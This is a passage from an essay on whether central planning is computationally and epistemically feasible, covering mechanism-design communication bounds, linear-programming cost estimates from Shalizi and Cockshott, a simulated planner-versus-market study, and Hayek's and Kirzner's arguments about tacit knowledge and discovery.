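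All these results assume that people answer truthfully. When a procedure finds the exact best allocation, giving people a reason to be truthful takes little extra communication. Nisan and Segal describe a scheme in which each person reports their own gain at the end and receives a payment equal to everyone else's gains. Each person then wants the total gain to be as large as possible, so has no reason to lie. With 1,000 participants, however, the organiser would pay out 999 times the total gain. It can recover the money through fees that depend only on other people's answers, but to set them it may have to solve the allocation problem again for each person, leaving that person out. This multiplies the communication by at most N + 1, where N is the number of participants. Lahaie and Parkes (2008), in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, found that confirming the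 right payments takes no extra communication if there is one unit of each good and each buyer wants only one item. With several units of each good, it can take as much communication as solving all the separate problems.

For other goals, making honesty worthwhile can take far more communication. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, constructed a rule for two people in which the right outcome depends on Anna's situation and on one of n yes-or-no facts that Ben knows. Anna says which fact matters and Ben answers, which takes about log n bits. But the only payments that make honesty worthwhile for Anna encode many of Ben's facts, so computing them takes about n bits. If Ben has a million facts, that is about a million bits instead of about twenty. The rule is artificial, and nobody would choose it to run an economy.

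What a procedure can achieve also depends on how strict a standard of honesty it must meet. The ordinary standard requires honesty to be each person's best policy as long as the others follow the rules. A stricter standard requires it to be best whatever the others do, even if they act irrationally. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, proved that under the stricter standard, no procedure that avoids chance and uses moderate communication can guarantee any fixed share of the best total, even when all items are substitutes. Under the ordinary standard, the same preferences allow an exact answer with moderate communication. The proved limit on the guaranteed share falls slowly as the number of items grows, halving with roughly 128 times as many items.

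Procedures that use chance can do much better. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) studies a seller who posts a price for each item and lets buyers come one at a time and buy what they like from what is left, as in a shop. Buyers gain nothing by lying, because the prices don't depend on what they say. With a few samples of what similar buyers want, the seller can set prices that secure nearly half of the best expected total for a wide class of preferences without complementary items. Squaring the number of items adds only a fixed number to the samples needed. But each sample must show what every buyer in it would choose at many different prices, which is more than a record of past sales shows.

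### What markets do about it, and whether a planner could copy them

Nisan and Segal's bounds apply to every procedure, including one run by an all-knowing oracle, so they limit markets, firms and planners alike. They rule out any planner or market that always finds the best allocation of complementary goods. Hayek's argument depends on markets doing better than planners, and these theorems give no reason to think they do.

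Real markets avoid the problem by not pricing every bundle. A car maker sells thousands of parts as one bundle and adds a price for each option. Twelve options allow 4,096 versions, but the price list has only thirteen entries. Shops post item prices and accept that some goods go unsold. A firm whose machines are useful only together buys them all, so nobody has to price each combination every day. Each of these practices loses some value compared with an ideal allocation, which nobody can identify.

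A planner could copy most of this. A state port can publish one price for a berth and another for two adjoining berths, and a state factory can sell standard models. Governments already sell radio spectrum licences in auctions that let bidders combine licences, with the state as the only seller.

The planner's task gets harder as more goods have to fit together at once. Suppose 1,000 ports each have ten berths, and a ship needs berths in only one port. Each port has 1,023 possible bundles of berths, so there are about a million in total. If the planner treated the 10,000 berths as one pool, the number of bundles would have over 3,000 digits. Doubling the number of ports doubles the total, but doubling the berths in each port to twenty raises it to about a billion. The planner can also leave each port's berths to its harbour master, who needs no instructions from the centre about them. If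 ships followed routes through many ports and needed a berth in each at a set time, neither the planner nor a market could divide the problem port by port.

Somebody also has to discover which goods belong together. In a market, a firm that offers a bundle nobody wants loses money, and one that finds a better bundle makes a profit until others copy it. The communication bounds don't measure this search, because they assume a known list of items and people who already know what each bundle is worth to them. To do the same search, a planner would need something like the full-scale experiments that Barone expected his ministry to run.

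## If the planner had all the data, could it compute the plan?

A planner who had collected every production recipe and stock figure would still have to work out what to produce. Leonid Kantorovich showed in 1939 how to state this as a mathematical problem, now called a linear programme. In 2012 Cosma Shalizi estimated that solving one for the whole Soviet economy would take about a thousand years. Newer methods make that estimate look much too high, at least for an economy without fixed costs, but no algorithm can supply the planner's goals.

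### A plan for coats and blankets

Suppose an economy has 100 kg of wool and 150 hours of labour. A coat takes 1 kg of wool and 3 hours, and a blanket takes 2 kg and 1 hour. The planner values a coat at 40 points and a blanket at 30. With c coats and b blankets, the problem is to maximise

40c + 30b

while keeping c + 2b ≤ 100 (wool) and 3c + b ≤ 150 (labour).

If the economy makes only coats, labour runs out at 50 coats, which score 2,000 points. If it makes only blankets, wool runs out at 50 blankets, which score 1,500. The best plan, 40 coats and 30 blankets, uses all the wool and labour and scores 2,500.

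With another 10 kg of wool, the best plan would be 38 coats and 36 blankets, which score 2,600. Each extra kilogram is therefore worth 10 points, which is the shadow price of wool. The shadow price of an hour of labour also happens to be 10.

The planner can use these prices to prove that no plan scores more than 2,500. At 10 points per kilogram of wool and 10 per hour of labour, the inputs cost 40 points for a coat and 30 for a blanket, the same values the planner gives the finished goods. Any plan therefore scores 10 points for every kilogram and every hour it uses, and only 250 kilograms and hours are available in total.

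Shadow prices also let people judge a new method without seeing the plan. Suppose a workshop finds a way to make a coat from 2 kg of wool in an hour and a half. At the shadow prices, the wool and labour are worth 35 points, less than the coat's value of 40, so the method would improve the plan. A limit on pollution would have a shadow price too, equal to the value of the extra output that slightly more pollution would allow.

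Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, writes the planning problem for a whole economy as choosing a list of outputs y to maximise v · y while keeping Cy ≤ x. The list v gives the value of each good, x gives the amount of each resource available, and the table C gives the amount of each resource needed to make one unit of each good. The example has two goods and two resources, but a real plan might have billions of each.

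### A thousand years

On a graph, the possible plans for coats and blankets fill a four-sided shape, and the best plan is at a corner. If a linear programme has a best plan, there is always one at a corner, but a large programme has too many corners to check them all. The simplex method, which the American mathematician George Dantzig developed in the 1940s, moves from corner to corner along the edges. Interior-point methods, which became practical in the 1980s, move through the inside of the shape.

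Shalizi based the estimate in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* on the best guarantee he knew for interior-point methods. With n variables, m constraints and an error of at most ε, the number of steps is proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε).

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, n, the total computation grows as n^3.5. In 2012, good commercial software on an ordinary desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. A plan for Nove's 12 million Soviet products would then be easy to compute. But if each product in each of a thousand places counts as a separate good, there are 12 billion variables, and the calculation takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long, which is roughly a thousand years.

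Computers would have to double in speed about 35 times to bring this back down to one second, which would take half a century at the historical rate. If the list of goods grew a millionfold instead of a thousandfold, computers would need about 70 doublings, or just over a century.

The formula already allows for error, and the computing time depends on the tolerance only through a logarithm, so even a much rougher plan would take a long time. Loosening the tolerance from one part in a million to one part in a hundred would cut a thousand years to about 330. Shalizi suspects that finding any plan that scores above some threshold is no easier than finding the best one, because a planner who could do it quickly could keep raising the threshold until no plan passed.

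The planner could also try computing only the prices and leaving the quantities to the firms. As far as Shalizi knew, though, finding the best prices was as hard as finding the best plan. The example suggests why, since multiplying the two shadow prices by the stocks of wool and labour gives 2,500, the score of the best plan. The prices also don't settle every quantity. At 10 points per kilogram of wool and 10 per hour of labour, a coat workshop breaks even whether it makes 4 coats or 40, so the planner would still have to send it a quantity or adjust the price as stocks changed.

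Splitting the problem into a thousand separate ones, each with 12 million variables, would cut the computing time to a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. But the problems aren't separate, because every industry draws on the same supply of labour. Shalizi imagines a planner who ignores such connections and gives each computer its own piece of the economy. Each computer would then be much like a firm, and the mismatches between their plans would be much like "the anarchy of the market".

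### Is the formula a good guide?

Shalizi's formula gives an upper limit on the time needed in the worst case. For 12 million variables and as many constraints, that limit is more than 10²⁵ steps, even before the accuracy factor. A desktop computer doing 100 billion steps a second would need over five million years. Yet Shalizi reports that ordinary software solved problems with that many variables in minutes. Because the formula overstates the time for 12 million variables by a factor of hundreds of billions, it is a poor guide to how much longer 12 billion would take.

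Practical software is so much faster largely because real constraint tables are sparse, meaning that almost all their entries are zero. Shalizi recognised that planning problems might have a structure that makes them easier, but he thought the most plausible such structure was an economy that splits into separate parts. A table can be very sparse even if the economy doesn't split this way, because goods that each need few inputs can still all depend on the same labour.

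How much sparseness helps depends on the method. Interior-point methods solve a large system of equations at every step, usually by eliminating one unknown after another. Eliminating the unknown for a good with many users, such as electricity, can link all its users to one another and fill in entries in the system that used to be zero. This is one reason interior-point methods run out of memory on very large problems.

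The guarantees have also improved since 2012. In 2019 the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that the number of steps need only grow as about n^2.37, even when the table is full. If 12 million variables take a second, 12 billion would take about five months instead of a thousand years. The result is theoretical because it relies on ways of multiplying tables of numbers that are too cumbersome for real computers.

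### Adding up the inputs

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell are the best-known advocates of planning by computer. They start from a list of the final goods that people should get and calculate how much of everything the economy must make to deliver them, as in the earlier example of steel and coal.

The computer works in rounds, adding the coal needed to make the steel, then the steel needed to produce that coal, and so on. In that example, each round cuts the remaining error to a hundredth of what it was.

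According to Shalizi, Cockshott showed in 1990 that solving the planner's equations by repeated approximation, to within an error of ε, takes about kn log(1/ε) steps if each of n goods has k inputs on average. With 12 million goods and 100 inputs each, one round takes 1.2 billion multiplications. If each round halves the error, 20 rounds reduce it a millionfold and take 24 billion multiplications, or 24 seconds on a computer that does a billion a second. With 12 billion goods, the same computer would need under seven hours. Solving the equations for 12 million goods by ordinary elimination, without using the fact that most goods are not inputs to most others, would take it more than 36,000 years. Estimates that planning is hopeless therefore mean little if they assume that every good is an input to every other.

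Shalizi accepts the step count, and points out that methods like this date from the early nineteenth century. He objects that Cockshott solved a different problem, because the calculation assumes that somebody has already decided how much of every good people should get and how to make each one. The calculation also doesn't check whether the economy has enough resources, but that check is easy to do at the end.

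Choosing methods of production is a large part of what Kantorovich's planner does. In the example, a coat could take 1 kg of wool and 3 hours of labour, or 2 kg and an hour and a half. When a kilo of wool and an hour of labour both cost 10 points, the first method costs 40 and the second 35. If wool cost 20 points and labour 5, the first would cost 35 and the second 47.5. So a planner can't just tell everyone to use the most efficient method, because which method is most efficient depends on how scarce everything else is. If each of 12 million goods has two methods, the number of combinations has more than 3.6 million digits.

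Cockshott and Cottrell's approach works better in one special case. If labour is the only scarce resource, and doubling all inputs always doubles output, then the methods that use the least labour are the same whatever people want to consume. Economists proved this result, the non-substitution theorem, in the middle of the twentieth century. A planner could then calculate how much labour each good takes, directly and indirectly, switch to any method that takes less, and repeat until no switch saved labour. Each round would take little more computation than the adding-up. But land, ores and existing machines are scarce too, and pollution has to be limited, so the theorem doesn't hold for a real economy. Shalizi says that Cockshott's later papers state the full optimisation problem but don't discuss how much longer it takes to solve.

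### Trade in pairs

A fair comparison must also count the computing a market does. The economist Robert Axtell studied an economy in which people meet in pairs and trade whenever both would gain. According to Shalizi, Axtell found that this brings prices to within ε of an equilibrium in a time proportional to n² log(1/ε), much faster than any centralised method Shalizi knew. Increasing n a thousandfold makes the process take a million times as long, so one second becomes about 12 days.

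The table assumes that each method takes one second for 12 million goods, so that readers can compare how fast the times grow. Cockshott's method and Axtell's traders solve different problems from the one Kantorovich's planner solves.

| Calculation | Growth | Time for 12 billion goods |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, by the guarantee Shalizi used | n^3.5 | About 1,000 years |
| Best plan, by the 2019 guarantee | n^2.37 | About 5 months |
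| An equilibrium through trade in pairs | n² | About 12 days |
| Inputs needed for a given list of final goods | n | About 17 minutes |

Trade in pairs is fast partly because Axtell's traders only have to reach some state in which they have little left to gain from trading, whereas Kantorovich's planner has to find the best plan for a particular set of values. The traders may trade at different prices along the way, and the result depends on who meets whom. If a farmer sells flour cheaply in the morning, before meeting a baker who would have paid double, the farmer ends the day poorer and the first buyer richer than if the farmer had met the baker first.

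Many pairs can also trade at the same time, so trading can take much less time than the number of steps suggests. A planner can divide work among many processors too, but Shalizi argued in 2012 that this would speed up a linear programme only if its table had a special structure, which economic problems probably lack. This was reasonable for the methods then in use, but the newest large solvers work differently.

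### Solving larger programmes

First-order methods start with a guess at both the plan and the shadow prices and improve each in turn, which avoids solving a system of equations at every step. Suppose the computer starts with 12 points for a kilogram of wool and 8 for an hour of labour. A coat then costs 36 points and is worth 40, so the computer plans more coats. A blanket costs 32 and is worth 30, so it plans fewer. The new plan needs too much labour, so the price of labour goes up, which makes coats less attractive. These adjustments can go round in circles, so practical versions use averages or look a step ahead to make them settle. This is very close to Oskar Lange's planning board, except that the trial and error takes place inside a computer, before any factory has acted on the prices.

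Each pass mostly involves multiplying the constraint table by a list of numbers. The time this takes is proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the table, and graphics processors (GPUs), which also run most AI models, are very good at it. Google's open-source solver PDLP works this way. In tests published in 2025, its developers ran it on eleven problems with between 125 million and 6.3 billion nonzero entries. On a single machine, it solved eight of them to within 1 per cent of the best possible value in under six days each. A leading commercial interior-point solver solved three and ran out of memory on the rest.

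With 100 inputs each, the 12 million Soviet products need 1.2 billion entries, which is within that range. Counting each product separately in a thousand places raises this to 1.2 trillion, about 190 times as many as in the largest test problem. At 16 bytes an entry, the table would take up 19 terabytes and fit in the memory of about a hundred large GPUs. If they made one pass over the table each second, 100,000 passes would take 28 hours and 10 million would take almost four months.

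Nobody can say in advance how many passes such a plan would need, because the number depends on the problem's structure as well as its size. It can be very large if many different plans are almost equally good. A planner who revises the plan every week could start from last week's answer, which should reduce the number of passes if little has changed. Today's computers may or may not be able to compute a full plan, but a thousand years no longer looks like a sensible estimate of the time it would take.

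### The algorithm of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to one of the oldest theoretical questions about linear programming. Mathematicians have known since Leonid Khachiyan's 1979 work on the ellipsoid method that linear programmes can be solved in weakly polynomial time, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The number of steps is then at most some fixed power of the problem's size, which includes the number of digits in the data. If the planner measured the wool as 100.0000001 kg instead of 100 kg, the guarantee would allow more steps.

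A strongly polynomial algorithm has a limit on its number of arithmetic steps that depends only on the number of variables and constraints, not on how many digits the data have. Whether one exists was the ninth problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of major open problems. OpenAI's paper gives such an algorithm. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the algorithm uses no randomness and that the proof checker Lean has verified the paper's key claims.

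This settles an important question in mathematics, but it probably changes very little for a planner, because the number of digits was never the main difficulty. A planner who knows the stock of wool to three digits has no use for a plan that is exact to thirty, and extra digits add only modestly to the time that existing methods take. The number of steps can also still be very large. "Polynomial" covers both n² and n²⁰, and a thousandfold increase in n multiplies n²⁰ by 10⁶⁰. To help a planner, the algorithm would have to outperform existing software on large sparse problems, which a better guarantee doesn't ensure.

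OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on the same day. The conjecture held that the number of edges one has to follow to get between two corners of a many-dimensional shape is at most some fixed power of the shape's size. It was still open in February 2026, when *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) described it as the central open problem in its area. The mathematician Gil Kalai, who ran an online collaboration on it in 2010, welcomes the answer in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026).

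The disproof means that a simplex method which visits only exact corners can't always finish in polynomial time. But Huiberts writes that the smallest shape in the proof has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, whereas the plan with 12 billion goods has only about 10¹⁰. Practical simplex software also slightly changes the limits as it runs, and she and her colleagues had already shown that simplex methods with such changes run in polynomial time.

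### Plants that are open or closed

All these methods assume that the planner can scale any activity up or down smoothly. But a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, one of Shalizi's examples, needs a crew, fuel and a runway even if it carries one passenger, so the planner must either run the whole flight or cancel it. With 50 such decisions there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. A computer that solved a linear programme for a million of them every second would take 36 years to try them all, and ten more decisions would raise that to over 36,000 years.

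Software avoids trying every combination of open and closed plants. It first lets every plant be partly open and solves the resulting linear programme, whose score can't be lower than that of the best real plan. It then picks one plant, solves the programme again with that plant fully open and with it fully closed, and drops either branch if its score is below that of a real plan already found. This often works well, but no known method is fast for every problem of this kind, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Shalizi notes that the fixed costs in a real economy might turn out to be easy to handle, but sees no reason to expect it.

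The planner has some reason for optimism when many plants share a few limits. Suppose a planner can open any of 1,000 equally valuable plants, which compete for ten scarce resources. At a corner of the linear programme, at most ten plants can be partly open. Closing those ten loses no more than the value of ten plants, or about 1 per cent of the total if nearly all the others are open. This is the same pattern as in Milgrom and Watt's markets, where the loss depended on the size of the largest plant. This helps less when each good has its own limits, because there are then about as many limits as goods. A planner deciding whether to build the one aluminium smelter a country needs can't count on the error being small.

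Fixed costs cause trouble for markets too. Shalizi argues that they lead to monopoly, and that the outcome can depend on who started first. The difficulty of computing the best plan therefore does not show that markets find it.

### A problem that no computer can solve?

Some Austrian economists have hoped for a stronger result, that no computer could solve the planner's problem, however long it ran. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) translates the foundations of Ludwig von Mises's theory of action into a formal logic that covers people, actions, goals, things and times. From its axioms and some explicit extra premises, the paper derives results such as the existence of opportunity cost and diminishing marginal utility. The proof checker Lean has confirmed that the axioms are consistent and verified several of the proofs.

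They also describe CALC, the problem of deciding whether a given economy has any feasible allocation that achieves a policy-maker's target. They state that CALC is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every economy, but they don't prove it. The claim appears in a section on future research and depends on a theory of production that the paper leaves for later. The present system doesn't include production, ownership, exchange, money or a policy-maker.

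The sketched argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Komendarczyk and colleagues say their extended theory will contain an economy for every program and input. If each economy could reach its target in just those cases where its program stops, an algorithm that solved CALC would also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

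Even a complete proof would have little bearing on real planning. It would show that no single method works for every economy the theory allows, including ones built to imitate arbitrary computer programs, but not that any particular economy is impossible to plan. Kantorovich's problem is decidable, since a linear programme has a finite number of corners and a computer could in principle check them all. Shalizi made the same distinction in 2012, when he called the difficulty one of "complexity, not computability". Undecidability would also apply to a market if a computer could simulate it.

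Komendarczyk and colleagues sketch another result, closer to Mises's argument. They say that no formula in their language without prices can express that an allocation is best for society as a whole, but that one can if prices are added. But the planner in the coat example, too, could compare goods, because somebody had assigned points to them. The sketch seems to support Mises's claim that a planner needs a common unit, but not his claim that the unit can come only from trade between owners.

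### A planner against a simulated market

Solving a planning problem in reasonable time doesn't show that the plan would be better than what a market achieves. Fernández Salguero's *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares the two in a simulation. Each simulated economy has 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner sees demand with some error, which averages about 3 per cent in one test. It works out the required output by solving an input-output system like the one for steel and coal, then gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. The simulation also includes a "meta-market" with stronger hedging and smoother prices.

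A scoring rule combines eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, poor quality, corruption and administrative cost, and averages the result over 25 sets of weights. Lower scores are better.

| | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training economies | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Five further economies | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The planner won in every economy, including 100 additional ones, and a search for disruptions that would make it lose to the meta-market found none. But Fernández Salguero argues that the design favours the planner and that the result doesn't show that planning is better in reality.

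The most important flaw is that only the planner uses the table of inputs. Firms in the simulated market don't buy materials from each other, so the two systems aren't running the same economy. This could help the market, since its firms never run short of parts, but it also means they can't respond to what other industries need. The scoring rule is also flawed because it compares the planner's total output with what consumers want, although some of that output should go to other factories.

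The market also lacks producers in many sectors, because the program assigns each of the 140 firms to one of the 150 sectors at random. In a typical economy, 61 sectors (40.7 per cent) get no firm, and none can enter later, however high the price rises. Informal suppliers and a built-in hedge provide some supply, but the planner sets a target for every sector from the start. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8 per cent of essential demand unmet and the market left 78 per cent. The planner has a rule that aims to meet at least 94 per cent of essential demand where capacity allows, while the market has no rationing or emergency reserve.

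Some of the scores don't test anything. The program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero in advance, so even the search for disruptions couldn't find any. Running more economies can't correct this, because each one uses the same assumptions. Fernández Salguero proposes giving both systems the same technology and at least one producer per sector, or letting firms enter new sectors at a cost.

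The simulation does offer some evidence about computing. Running 90 rounds of calculation on its largest input-output system, which has 2,600 sectors, took about eight thousandths of a second. As Fernández Salguero says, the calculation isn't the main obstacle for systems of a few thousand sectors. But like Cockshott's method, this calculation adds up inputs and doesn't choose between methods of production.

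### Where do the points come from?

The plan for coats and blankets needed a value for each good, 40 points for a coat and 30 for a blanket, which no factory could report. A plan with 12 billion goods needs 12 billion such values. One person assigning a value every second without a break would take 380 years, and Shalizi points out that a single planner would have to make most of them up or follow some arbitrary rule. Ten thousand officials could assign them all in about eight working weeks. Shalizi thinks a group might do better than one person, but it would have to find a way to divide the work, and many of its values would still be arbitrary.

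Kantorovich avoided individual values by fixing the proportions of goods in advance and maximising the number of sets. If the planner wants one blanket for every coat, a set takes 3 kg of wool and 4 hours of labour, and the wool runs out after 33 sets with about 17 hours left over. That plan is worth about 2,330 points on the earlier scale, compared with 2,500. Somebody still has to choose the proportions, and the wrong ones waste labour.

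Citizens could vote on the values, but nobody can read a plan with 12 billion entries. They could vote on a summary instead, such as more housing and fewer cars. Officials would then have to decide which houses and which cars, and Shalizi argues that those details depend on values as much as the summary does. A firm has a simpler task, because it can compare a coat and a blanket by the profit each brings in. A market has its own bias, because it gives more weight to the wishes of people with more money.

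The planner could also let people shop. If coats sell out and blankets pile up, coats should get more points next time. Shalizi thinks that both Lange and Hayek were right about the importance of this kind of feedback, and that nobody has proposed an equally rich and easy-to-use substitute. It lets the planner learn what people want instead of guessing, but only after the coats have been made.

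## Can the relevant knowledge be sent to a centre at all?

The limits described so far are all limits of capacity, so faster lines, more officials or better software could ease them. Many critics of planning think a planner with unlimited capacity would fail anyway. They argue that people can't put some of what they know into words, that some facts don't exist until people trade and compete, and that people who could report the truth often do better by lying.

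### Knowledge that people can't state

Michael Polanyi later became known for the idea of tacit knowledge, that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, someone who rides a bicycle well usually can't explain how they balance.

*AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, describes a bank manager meeting a local businessman who wants more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from earlier meetings, but she takes these in as a single impression and couldn't list them.

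A planner may not need the list, since "don't extend this loan" is a short message. The difficulty comes in comparing one person's impression with another's. Suppose a hundred managers each recommend a loan and the centre can fund ten. Every manager thinks well of their own client, so the centre has to know whose judgement to trust. If good judges pick sound borrowers 60 per cent of the time and poor ones 40 per cent, the centre needs about 40 past loans, on average, to be 95 per cent sure that a good judge is good. A bank manager makes that many loans quickly, but somebody who decides where to build steelworks may not make 40 such decisions in a career. The head office of a private bank has the same difficulty, though a borrower it turns down can try another bank.

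Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He said that people's most useful skills are mostly not ones they could recite in detail or "report to a government agency". These skills consist largely of an ability to notice certain conditions, which people can use well only when the market shows them which goods others want and how urgently. *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem* (Kirzner 1984) quotes a later passage in which Hayek added that people discover what they know only when they face a problem where it helps. A machinist may know that an old lathe can cut a soft alloy but have no reason to think of it until alloy parts run short. A questionnaire would miss this however articulate the machinist was. The American economist Don Lavoie brought Polanyi's idea into the planning debate and devoted an appendix to it in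 *National Economic Planning* (1985).

Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who advocate planning by computer, have written the most detailed reply. In *Information and Economics* (1997), they object to Hayek's view that knowledge is in people's minds. They point out that no single mind has ever run an administration, and argue that the information is mostly in ledgers and forms. Firms now keep their inputs and outputs in spreadsheets, which they could easily send to a planner. Even Hayek's shipper, who made his living by knowing about half-empty steamers, has a modern counterpart in SABRE, the computerised booking system that helped American Airlines become the world's largest airline in the 1970s.

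Cockshott and Cottrell accept that some knowledge is too specific to send to the centre, such as which worker is fastest or which machine is unreliable. They say a factory can use this knowledge on the spot to meet a central target, as the plants of a large private company do. They also admit that a spreadsheet can show that a factory gets good results but not how. Their remedy is to send engineers from the better factory to the worse one. They note that a private firm may have no way to learn a rival's method short of industrial espionage.

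This is a strong reply to the idea that local knowledge can never leave the place where it arose. But SABRE works partly because an airline seat is a standard item with a number, a date and a route, whereas space on a steamer varies and might suit timber but not livestock. Leaving knowledge in the factory also works only for decisions that the factory can make alone, and knowledge of what customers need has to reach it from outside. Cockshott and Cottrell accept Alec Nove's point that if the centre sets only broad totals, factories can't know which sizes and types their customers need.

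Polanyi himself used driving as an example of a skill that studying theory could not replace, and self-driving cars now exist. So a machine with enough examples can learn a skill that nobody can put into words. The Cosmos Institute accepts this but says that the bank manager is interpreting a person, which is a different kind of task. It adds that whoever assembles the training data has already decided what to record, perhaps the transcript and the financial figures but not the handshake. This is true, but it doesn't show that the omission matters. Lenders have used statistical scores for consumer credit for decades, and those leave out the handshake too. The Institute doesn't compare the default rates of the two methods, which would be the useful test. Newer AI systems have reopened the larger question of how much know-how can be turned into records.

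### Facts that don't exist until somebody tries

In 1979 Sony launched the Walkman, a portable tape player that couldn't record. According to the Cosmos Institute, the company's surveys had consistently found no demand for one, but its co-founder Akio Morita overruled his colleagues. He had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach. Better surveys would probably not have helped, because people came to want the product partly by seeing it in use.

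Hayek's lecture contains the classic statement of this argument. He compares competition to a sporting event or an examination, which would be pointless if everyone knew the winner beforehand. Economists usually start from a given list of scarce goods, but in his view competition has to reveal which things are goods and how scarce they are. He concedes that the market produces less than would be possible if all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire were in one computer, but argues that nobody knows a way of getting it there.

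Israel Kirzner, a student of Mises, explained why a planner can't simply commission research. A man searching for a colleague's phone number may not realise that it is on the list beside his telephone, that she is in the same room, or that she is the wrong person to ask. A search can fill only the gaps that the searcher knows about. Central planners know in a general way that other people hold facts they lack, but not where to look for them. Kirzner therefore denied that knowledge is just another scarce resource, to be acquired until the next piece costs more than it is worth.

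Kirzner thought that markets deal with this kind of ignorance through prices that are wrong. In a story of his that the Cosmos Institute retells, a mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a plastic container, which she could have put together for less than a dollar. The gap of more than four dollars is a reward for whoever notices it first, and nobody has to know in advance who that will be. The theorems about message size describe prices at which supply already matches demand, and Kirzner thought that assuming markets are near that point begs the question. But he wrote that we know very little about how profit opportunities catch people's attention, and he claimed only that markets combat the problem without wholly conquering it. In a later essay, *The Economic Calculation Debate*, he argued that the dispute over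 socialism led Austrian economists to see the market as a process of discovery.

In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Oskar Lange returned to his dispute with Hayek and wrote that his answer would now be "so what's the trouble?" He argued that the planner could put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age, and a poor one, since it is slow, may never settle, and causes real people gains and losses with every trial price. He conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that forecasts of what consumers will buy would still need confirmation from actual sales. He also wrote that the television industry creates the demand for television sets, "not the other way round". The Cosmos Institute makes a similar point about the Walkman, but Lange drew the opposite lesson,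 that society should take long-term investment out of the market because present prices reflect only present conditions.

Cockshott and Cottrell agree that people don't have finished preferences. They observe that Christmas shoppers often don't know what they want until they see the goods. They conclude that a planner doesn't need to ask people for their preferences, because it can watch what sells. They also think computers have an advantage in searching for better arrangements. A computer can try out thousands of possible economies without moving any goods, whereas a market can try only one at a time, at the speed of real deliveries.

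They also compared how much communication the two systems need. In their market, each firm asks its suppliers for prices, receives quotations, sends orders and gets dispatch notes, a total of four messages per supplier in every round. In their planned economy, firms send the centre their recipes once and afterwards report little more than their stocks, while the centre sends out the orders. From the second round on, the plan needs about half as much communication as the market, provided the recipes don't change. If a fifth of them changed in each round, it would need about 60 per cent as much, and if they all did, almost as much as the market. The model also has a fixed list of products, so it leaves out the discoveries that Hayek and Kirzner had in mind.

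Hayek admitted that nobody can test how well competition discovers things, because the tester would already have to know what there was to discover. He thought a test with planted facts was possible but would be of little interest. The American economist Vernon Smith has run many such tests since the 1960s, and *Discovery processes, science, and ‘knowledge–how’* (Smith, 2015) relates them to Hayek's ideas. In a typical experiment, each buyer learns privately what an imaginary good is worth to them, each seller learns what it costs, and they call out bids and offers. Prices usually settle within a few rounds near the level where supply equals demand, although only the experimenter knows all the figures. This is good evidence that markets can combine facts spread among the traders, but not that they can find facts nobody had, because the experimenter supplied all of them.

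### Could a planner run experiments?

Barone expected his ministry to experiment, and a state electronics company could have a director as stubborn as Morita, but somebody has to permit the trial. If a single committee would approve an unusual but good idea 10 per cent of the time, the idea will probably never get a trial. If ten committees decide independently and any one of them can approve it, its chance rises to 65 per cent. More bad ideas also get through, since one that each committee would approve 2 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of approval by at least one of the ten. A planner can set up ten committees, but they help only if they disagree, so the planner has to tolerate state agencies working against each other. Lavoie and other Austrians would call this rivalry, and consider it the part of the market that a plan exists to remove.

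A planner also needs a measure of success, which is fairly easy to find for a consumer product. If a state workshop sells 10,000 tape players at £40 each, and the parts and labour cost £300,000 at the planning board's prices, the £100,000 surplus means about the same as a profit would to a private firm. A new machine that won't pay off for fifteen years is harder to judge, because its value depends on prices that nobody can observe yet. Private investors with different forecasts can back them with their own money. *Economic Calculation in Light of Advances in Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (Lambert and Fegley, 2023) follows Mises in arguing that the numbers needed for capital accounting don't exist unless consumers and entrepreneurs produce them by trading. Lange's board would get numbers from managers' orders, but the disagreement is about whether those numbers would be any good if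 the managers risked none of their own money.

Losses also move money away from people with poor judgement. Suppose two investment funds start with £100 million each, and one gains 10 per cent a year while the other loses 10 per cent. After ten years they have about £259 million and £35 million, so the better judge controls 88 per cent of the money, and no official had to assess either of them. A planner could give state funds budgets that grow and shrink in the same way, but would then have to let a failing fund fail, even if the planner could rescue it and its shipyard employed half a town. Governments in market economies also rescue banks and car makers, so the two systems differ in degree here. But a planner who kept strictly to the rule would have created something very like a capital market under public ownership.

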